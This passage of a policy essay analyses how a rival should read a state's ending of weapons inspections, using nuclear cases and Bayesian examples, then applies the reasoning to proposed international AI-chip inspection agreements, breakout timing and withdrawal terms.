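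The model's peaceful outcome requires perfect transparency, which no inspection regime provides. Greater transparency also does not always reassure a rival. In June 2025, inspectors could still measure almost all of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and better inspections would not have made the uranium less dangerous.

The clock matters because weapons take time to build. A post on Duck of Minerva that replies to Debs and Monteiro points out that this delay gives a rival a window in which to attack before the balance of power shifts. Inspectors help the rival to judge how much of the window is left. Without them, it has to allow for a breakout that began the day they left:

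shortest time left = breakout time − time without inspectors.

If breakout takes a year and inspectors have been away for a month, the rival still has at least eleven months. If breakout takes 12 days, as an American official estimated for Iran in 2023, the host could have finished before the month was half over. The minimum time the rival can count on is the same whether the host started at once or has done nothing, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the host wants.

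The longer inspections have been stopped, the more hidden progress a rival has to allow for, but other monitoring can limit this estimate. If satellites would reveal an early stage of the work and have not done so, the rival can assume that the host has not reached it. The time since inspections ended also matters less when a completed breakout would change little. CENJOWS (2026) notes that Russia's suspension of New START left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a working verification framework for the first time since 1972. But each country still had enough weapons to deter the other, so a few dozen hidden warheads would not have decided a war.

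### Leaving as a threat

A government in a dispute has reason to exaggerate its resolve, so its rival discounts what it says. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to be believed. They can sink costs by taking an expensive step, such as mobilising troops, that they pay for up front whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that people at home will punish them if they back down.

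A host often gives up little by ending inspections. By the time they ended inspections, Russia had long stopped using its right to inspect American bases, and North Korea had already lost its oil deliveries. The host's reputation may still suffer. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt compared how often states ratified agreements with a country before and after it left a multilateral treaty. Over the seven years after the withdrawal, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it, while states outside the treaty did not react this way. That is a real loss, but a state does not have to be bent on war to accept it.

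Hosts have found it easier to commit themselves in advance to ending inspections. In December 2020, Iran's parliament set a deadline for sanctions relief. The government could not maintain inspectors' access past the deadline without defying parliament, which made its threat to end that access more believable abroad.

Mobilising troops costs money but also improves a state's chances if war comes. In Slantchev's model in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), this combination leaves room for bluffing. Similarly, when North Korea removed the seals on its fuel rods, it put pressure on Washington to make concessions and moved closer to a bomb in case Washington refused.

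*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the other side does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are incurred at once, but the state can recover some of them by carrying out its threat. Admitting inspectors resembles an instalment cost because every visit exposes something. A host that ends inspections withdraws a reassurance, even if it has no threat to make. In Quek's experiments, instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, so the loss of a few token visits should alarm a rival less than the loss of thorough ones. Reducible costs added credibility even when they were low, which gives a rival reason to take notice when a host spends money on a plant that will repay it only if it makes bomb material.

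A state wants its rival to receive all these signals, but a host planning a secret breakout wants its rival to notice nothing, at least until it has finished. A public announcement with a deadline and a list of demands therefore suggests bargaining, whereas a host with something to hide might prefer to keep the inspectors and steer them away from one building. A rival can't safely rely on this distinction, though, because the threat to end inspections is frightening only if the host might really be preparing to break out, so a host that is bluffing has to look as if it is preparing to do so.

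States often threaten to leave an agreement in order to renegotiate it. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) draws on a dataset of 488 exits since 1914, about 80% of them voluntary, and concludes that leaving is usually a last attempt to renegotiate. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. North Korea used its 1993 notice to leave the NPT in much the same way. By some calculations, states never carry out about 90% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave come back.

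These figures should make a rival slower to assume the worst, but they come from a different setting. The dataset covers organisations with at least three member states and a secretariat, which excludes New START and the INF Treaty. Leaving an organisation such as the postal union also brings a country no closer to a weapon, whereas a host that bargains for six months without inspectors has had that time to work unseen, whatever it originally intended.

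### How much should a rival change its mind?

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the signal might be. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the host plans a breakout. It expects a host with such a plan to end inspections 60% of the time, and a host without one to do so 10% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

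(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 40%.

In a hypothetical group of a hundred such hosts, ten plan a breakout, and six of those end inspections. Nine of the ninety hosts with no such plan also end inspections. Six of the fifteen hosts that end inspections are therefore planning a breakout, which is 40%, compared with 10% of the whole group. The rival has good reason to be four times as worried as before, but the host is still more likely than not to have no such plan.

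Now suppose 30% of hosts without a plan end inspections because of protests, epidemics or quarrels over visas. Then 27 innocent hosts join the six with a plan, and the probability of a plan rises only to 6 ÷ 33, or about 18%. If a pandemic stops every inspection, the rival learns nothing about the host and should keep its estimate at 10%. The same holds if the inspecting side withdraws its people for reasons unrelated to the host's plans.

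The starting suspicion matters at least as much.

| Initial probability of a breakout plan | After inspections end, if 10% of innocent hosts end them | After inspections end, if 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 40% | 18% |
| 30% | 72% | 46% |

Two governments can thus see the same event, reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Iraq's past strongly influenced the CIA's judgment. According to Time's summary of the agency's own 2006 review, analysts believed Saddam was lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. The review also faulted analysts for not looking at events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship", according to the National Security Archive, which got it declassified. A frightened, secretive government may obstruct inspectors even when it has nothing to hide, so its obstruction is weaker evidence of guilt than a more open government's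 would be.

What the rival should do depends on how much a successful breakout would harm it, as well as on the probability. If it believes a breakout would leave it defenceless, it may act at 18%, especially if it has no time to learn more, whereas it may wait even at 40% if it could tolerate the result.

### Facts that change the estimate

A rival should raise or lower its estimate based on who ended access, how much notice they gave, what reason they offered, what monitoring continued, and what else the host did. The table lists these facts for the main cases.

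| Case | Who ended access | Notice and stated reason | Monitoring that continued | What else the host did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 2001 | Both, by agreement | 13 years; the agreed term was over | Satellites | Had destroyed its missiles by 1991 | No crisis; treaty lasted until 2019 |
| Iraq, December 1998 | Inspecting side, after Iraqi obstruction | Hours; air strikes were coming | Satellites, intercepts, defectors | Had banned inspections that autumn | Bombed the same day; no stockpiles found later |
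| North Korea, December 2002 | Host | Days; the freeze was over | Satellites | Unsealed fuel rods and plutonium plant; left the NPT | No attack; nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iraq, March 2003 | Inspecting side | One day; invasion was coming | Satellites, intercepts | Was destroying missiles | Invaded two days later; no stockpiles found |
| Iran, February 2021 | Host, in part | Two months; sanctions | Basic inspections; cameras | Enriched uranium to 60% from April | Four years of bargaining, then attack |
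| Iran, June 2025 | Inspecting side; host then blocked a full return | None; air strikes | Satellites; later, visits to undamaged sites | Suspended cooperation by law | Attacked again in 2026; uranium still unaccounted for |
| New START, 2020–2023 | Both at first, then Russia | None; pandemic, then sanctions and Ukraine | Satellites; Russian data until 2023 | Promised to keep to the limits | No large build-up seen; treaty expired in 2026 |

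Attacks came soonest when the inspecting side withdrew, because the attackers had already decided to strike. A host's own decision to restrict or end access was a poor guide to when a war would start. North Korea and Russia ended access themselves, and the United States attacked neither. Iran first reduced access more than four years before the strikes of June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again within eight months of its suspending cooperation in July 2025, but they had already bombed it before the suspension.

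The host's other actions are probably the best guide to its intentions. A stated reason is easy to give, but a rival can check whether it accounts for everything the host has done. North Korea said it needed electricity, but that did not explain all of its actions. Suppose a host planning a breakout is five times as likely as an innocent one to open a plant that its stated reason does not require. Discovering such a plant would raise the estimated chance that the host is planning a breakout from 18% to about 53%. If the host instead leaves cameras running, and an innocent host is three times as likely to do that, the estimate falls from 18% to about 7%.

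Adding up such updates works only if the clues are independent, and often they share a cause. A host that fears an air strike may bar inspectors, move its uranium and refuse to report where it went, all for the same reason. A rival that counted these as three independent signs of a breakout would become far too confident.

Advance notice also helps a rival judge whether a host is bargaining or racing ahead, since a state that wants to win a race gains little by warning its rivals. Iran gave two months' warning of its first cut to inspections, while North Korea gave one day's notice that it was leaving the NPT. But notice is only mild evidence, because a host can use a long negotiation as cover, and a host under attack can't give notice.

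Continued monitoring makes the host look less guilty, leaves the rival with fewer gaps to fill, and gives earlier warning of a dash. Russia's data exchanges had these effects during the pandemic.

### The limits of a few famous crises

Seven episodes cannot establish a general rule, and these seven are famous largely because something went wrong. Most delays and quarrels in the IAEA's routine work, such as a cancelled visit that inspectors carry out a month later, never become crises, and historians don't write books about them. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*, by the scholars who compiled the dataset on exits, similarly warns against judging all departures by the recent, high-profile ones.

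This selection distorts one input to the Bayesian example. Famous cases can suggest how often dangerous hosts end inspections, but they provide almost no evidence of how often harmless hosts do. Changing the rate for harmless hosts moved the answer from 40% to 18%, and anyone who learns only from Iraq, North Korea and Iran will probably set that rate too low.

The cases also influenced one another. North Korea cited the invasion of Iraq as a reason to distrust inspections, and Iran had seen the United States use inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence. Later hosts may therefore have had innocent reasons that earlier ones lacked for refusing access.

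Larger studies provide only indirect evidence. Schmidt measures cooperation, not conflict, after a state leaves a treaty. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* covers 22 agreements since the First World War and rates 13 as successful, five as partly successful and four as failures. Some agreements ended in disputes without a war between the parties. But the study counts war against an agreement's success, so it can't show that an agreement's failure causes war.

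Bad relations might also cause both the end of inspections and the conflict that follows. *Arms control agreements*, a thesis on treaties signed between 1816 and 1987, found that treaties limiting weapons were more likely than treaties on the conduct of war to follow and precede periods of low tension. If states sign such treaties when relations are good, they may abandon them when relations are bad, and a later war might have happened anyway.

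None of these studies tests whether ending inspections makes conflict more likely. To test that, researchers would need a list of interruptions that includes the uneventful ones. They would then have to compare hosts that lost their inspectors with hosts that kept theirs and faced equally hostile rivals.

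## If AI inspectors were sent away

No state has admitted AI inspectors, so a forecast of what would happen if one sent them away has to rest on the nuclear cases and on calculations about chips. Of the three effects, timing is the easiest to estimate, because the length of a training run depends mainly on its size and on the number of chips.

### How soon a state could finish a forbidden run

Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents at declared sites, slightly fewer than Colossus 2 holds, and expels the inspectors. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take

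5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in MIRI's draft) | 10²⁶ FLOP (more than most 2026 Claude models) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 4.8 months |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 2 weeks |

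Two weeks is close to the 12 days that Iran would have needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb, according to an American official's estimate in 2023. But governments know what a bomb can do, while nobody knows how much training produces a model that would change the balance of power. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So a state that passed their limit after 42 minutes would have broken the agreement but might have gained little.

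The table also leaves out preparation time. The host might have to remove monitoring equipment and replace the slow cables that MIRI's drafters want between chips. It could write the software while inspectors were still there, but it would have to wait until they left to replace the cables, because they would notice new ones. Slow cables would therefore lengthen breakout time, as the limits on centrifuges and uranium did in the 2015 deal with Iran. But that deal took away most of what Iran needed. An AI agreement that let companies keep running their existing models would leave most of the chips in place, so breakout time would be short from the start.

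### What shortens the clock, and what lengthens it

A host could improve its best existing model through post-training, without having to train a new one from scratch. MIRI's draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which a million chips would reach in about four minutes.

A state could also use copied weights, its own or a rival's. If it loses a data centre, it may still have its models on a drive somewhere else, whereas it would have to replace lost enriched uranium by enriching more. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of AI 2040, predicts that a state breaking a deal would keep copying its weights and research findings out of its data centres to get a head start on rebuilding after an attack.

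Inference chips could shorten the timeline further. If AI systems already do much of the work of AI research, as Cotra concluded they do at Anthropic, a host could move chips from serving customers to research within hours. A rival might then have no single large training run to time or interrupt.

The time a secret programme would need to catch up can also shrink while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, because it makes most of its progress by copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme would progress faster the later it started.

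| When the secret programme starts | Time for the follower to catch up | Time for an equal rival to gain a decisive lead, if 12 months' progress is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 7.0 months |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 3.9 months |

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. A country receives a payoff C if both comply, T if it advances and nobody responds, and R if the rival finds out in time and both race. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the rival has w months to respond, cheating does not pay when

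m × w ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)].

With Gan's payoffs, the right side is 0.383, and a 32% chance of timely detection is enough for deterrence. As w shrinks, m has to rise, which raises the cost of monitoring. After 18.9 months in the main example, that cost exceeds what either country gains from the pause. If restarting development takes two months, this happens after 10.9 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. Deterrence in this sense also offers limited reassurance, because a country that tried a secret programme anyway would still have a 68% chance of success.

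An embargo would slow hosts that depended on a rival's chips. They could finish a training run with the chips they had, but would struggle to replace them. According to IFP, previous generations of AI chips have stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, so an embargo would do more to restrain a long race than a two-week dash. Chips that needed a rival's regular permission to operate would restrain a host more, since the rival could refuse to renew it.

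### A resumed race and a supply cut-off

An expulsion is public, so the rival could restart its own development at once. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this makes an agreement more stable, because a state that breaks it gains only the time before the other side notices. That lead could be larger if the agreement had put locks on both sides' chips, because a state that had secretly learnt to disable them could start immediately while its rival was still working out how to unlock its own.

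This makes expelling inspectors a poor way to begin a breakout, unless the host has already prepared in secret or expects the inspectors to discover the work soon.

Proponents of whole-lab inspection at AI Frontiers expect a harsher reaction than a race. If either country refused or later revoked access, they argue, the other could still slow its rival's AI development through export controls or sabotage of key suppliers. It could also attack training runs directly, for example by corrupting the data or using malicious software to damage the chips, as Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges.

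These measures work at different speeds. Export controls affect the chips a host has yet to receive, so they could not stop a run on a million chips already in its data centres. A cyberattack might stop it, but only if the attacker had found a way in beforehand. Sabotaging suppliers could also harm the saboteur, since both countries depend on many of the same factories.

### Sabotage and strikes

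*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of such attacks. A state that tried to gain a monopoly through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, beginning with espionage and covert interference and going as far as strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It says it is describing a situation that may soon exist and is not calling for attacks. It presents inspections as a way for states to avoid sabotage by showing that they are not seeking such a monopoly. A host that expelled inspectors would lose that protection.

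Losing inspectors would also make it harder for states to choose the right targets for sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to observe one another's progress, and that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Without inspectors, a rival might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat also requires clear red lines and both the ability and the will to carry out sabotage. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet weak enough for a rival state to get in. Each attack might also teach the victim to close a weakness, until the attacker had no methods left. Wildeford is similarly doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

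Critics also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage can be a proportionate defence. This argument assumes the rival knows a bid for dominance is under way, but after inspectors are expelled, the rival might only suspect one.

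A strike on an American or Chinese data centre would risk a war between nuclear powers, so covert sabotage seems much more likely, at least at first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that this kind of deterrence raises the risk of escalation and would probably be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. It adds that a race also raises that risk.

### Preventive war and demonstrated restraint

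A rival that expected to become defenceless might attack anyway. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reduce this danger if its adversaries feared that powerful AI would give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. They propose that the United States show it would not use such an advantage to threaten other countries' survival, for instance by making public commitments or by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models' behaviour.

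The paper identifies two problems with such promises. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage, because the gains would outweigh any damage to its reputation. A sincere government might be replaced, or might change its mind once it had overwhelming power.

The United States can demonstrate restraint more easily if its adversaries are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that it will get one, or that it would use one against them. Making a US attack seem less likely might then be enough to prevent a war. But a government that had just expelled its rival's inspectors would be asking the rival to accept promises in place of evidence. It would do better to build a record of restraint while the inspectors were still there.

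Two proposals from RAND would make states less afraid of falling behind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the US AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. A government that expected to survive a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack when inspectors left.

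### If Plan A collapsed

According to Friedman, AI 2040's own analysis gives the deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. AI 2040 argues that a hidden project could not keep up, but that argument would not apply if a government stopped cooperating and took over the chips at its declared sites.

Forethought calls these chips "dry tinder". Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while regulators held back software progress. AI 2040 estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, about five times faster. If Plan A collapsed in 2033, an intelligence explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion could take less than a day.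 A state could also gain a sudden advantage by using all the published algorithms that regulators had banned.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which Mowshowitz describes as a version of MAIM. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China regularly sent them coded messages. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the deal, the other could destroy its chips.

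Forethought doubts that a government would attack another country's data centres for breaking the deal. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also protect the country that broke the deal. If China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's, and both economies would suffer enormously. China would also fall further behind. The American lead in chips would grow from about two to one to ten to one, because each country would be left with the chips it had kept in storage.

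As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests letting AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but if inspections broke down for an innocent reason, such as a technical fault, it could trigger destruction that no government could undo. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software advance slowly, which would leave less compute for a race if the deal failed. Its objection matters less to people who think an uncontrolled race would almost certainly be fatal.

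### Why a rival might be wrong to expect a breakout

A host could have many other reasons to send AI inspectors away. It might catch them spying, as Iraq accused UNSCOM of doing. It might use their access as leverage in a dispute over chip exports, or close its laboratories after a theft of model weights until it found the culprit. A new government might dislike its predecessor's agreement, as Trump disliked the nuclear deal with Iran.

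These reasons are at least as plausible for AI as for nuclear weapons, because the inspectors would see commercial secrets and the countries already quarrel over chips and copied models. In the Bayesian example, when the rate of innocent exits was high, an exit raised the probability of a breakout plan from 10% to only 18%.

A host might also gain less from a breakout than its rival fears. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The follower slows down once it is ahead because it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. Its temporary lead would then matter only if it could use it at once, for example in a cyberattack. Patell and Guest add that a decisive advantage would require a country to reduce the harm from retaliation,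 including nuclear retaliation, to a tolerable level. They consider such an advantage possible but far from certain.

A host that broke no rules while inspectors were away could have trouble proving it later. When inspectors return to a nuclear plant, they can at least weigh the uranium they find. AI inspectors could count the chips again, but they could not determine from the count what the chips had computed in the meantime, or whether a copy of a new model was on a drive in another building.

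### Leaving the MIRI agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would last indefinitely but would let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the NPT. The state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help inspectors certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous AI. It would have to hand over its advanced chip-making equipment and every registered cluster, or make them permanently inoperable.

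The draft also authorises members to take "protective actions" as a last resort against anyone building superintelligence, including states that have left. These range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat had gone. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a state that had left would no longer be bound by that promise and would be the most likely to retaliate.

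Scher and colleagues recognise that such terms may not stop a determined state from withdrawing, as the NPT did not stop North Korea. One drafter has also admitted little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms. The draft mentions stronger measures but does not adopt them: switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, chips that need approval from several countries to keep working, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize them.

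Strict terms could also put states off joining. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that governments will want a realistic way out because their views of AI will probably change quickly. Finke also argues that a state with too little freedom is more likely to cheat. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long and members would need to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

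| Agreement | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Lapsed after Japan gave notice |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | North Korea gave one day, counting its 1993 notice |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Russia suspended the treaty without leaving it |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons (2017) | 12 months, extended during a war | No state has left |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | Proposal |
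| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Proposal |

MIRI answers that staying out would be unattractive too, since members would deny outsiders chips and might disrupt their AI projects. That could persuade smaller countries, but not the United States and China, which would have to form the coalition before it could apply such pressure. At the start, those two countries alone would govern the agreement. If the United States left, it would have to dismantle its AI industry under Chinese supervision, and it is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this in advance.

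Notice periods also do not solve the problem of lost inspections. Russia and Iran both kept inspectors out without leaving their treaties. A state that ignored the rules could finish a two-week training run long before a notice period of four or twelve months ended.

### Keeping a dispute from becoming a breakout

An AI agreement needs rules for interrupted inspections as well as for withdrawal. The pause in New START inspections during the pandemic had no firm end date, which made it easier for Russia to refuse to resume them. An AI agreement could list acceptable reasons for a pause, limit its length and set the date on which inspections resume. Iran's demand for a wartime inspection procedure suggests that the list should include armed conflict.

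An agreement could also specify what happens to the chips when inspections are paused. MIRI's draft would require operators to switch off chips whose work inspectors could not confirm. If this rule also applied during a pause, satellites could check whether a large site had shut down by observing its heat and cooling equipment. A host with a genuine complaint about spying could then send inspectors home without starting the clock. But switching off a whole data centre would be expensive, and few hosts would accept it for long. Limiting the rule to the clusters best suited to training would cost less, though the host could still use the others for research by AI systems.

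Sensors that keep recording after inspectors leave would help only if the host could not withhold the evidence, as Iran withheld its camera recordings. Cankaya's network taps would make withholding harder, because the inspecting side would already have hashes of the records and could ask for the matching records when its inspectors returned. The method would fail if the host disconnected the taps or did secret work on other chips, but a disconnected tap would be an early warning.

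Responses could increase in steps, as the American ones did after Russia suspended New START. The American responses did not bring Russia back, but they avoided a worse confrontation. AI may leave less time for each step. MIRI's draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, which would leave nine days of a two-week run. Gan's results suggest that these deadlines should shorten as a pause goes on, because a secret programme would need less time.

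A channel for explanations, such as the US–China incident channel, would be most useful if the two sides kept other checks running while they talked, as the US and the Soviet Union did at Votkinsk in 1990. An explanation is also more useful if it includes something the rival can check. For example, a host that accused inspectors of spying could show the device it found to experts from a third country.
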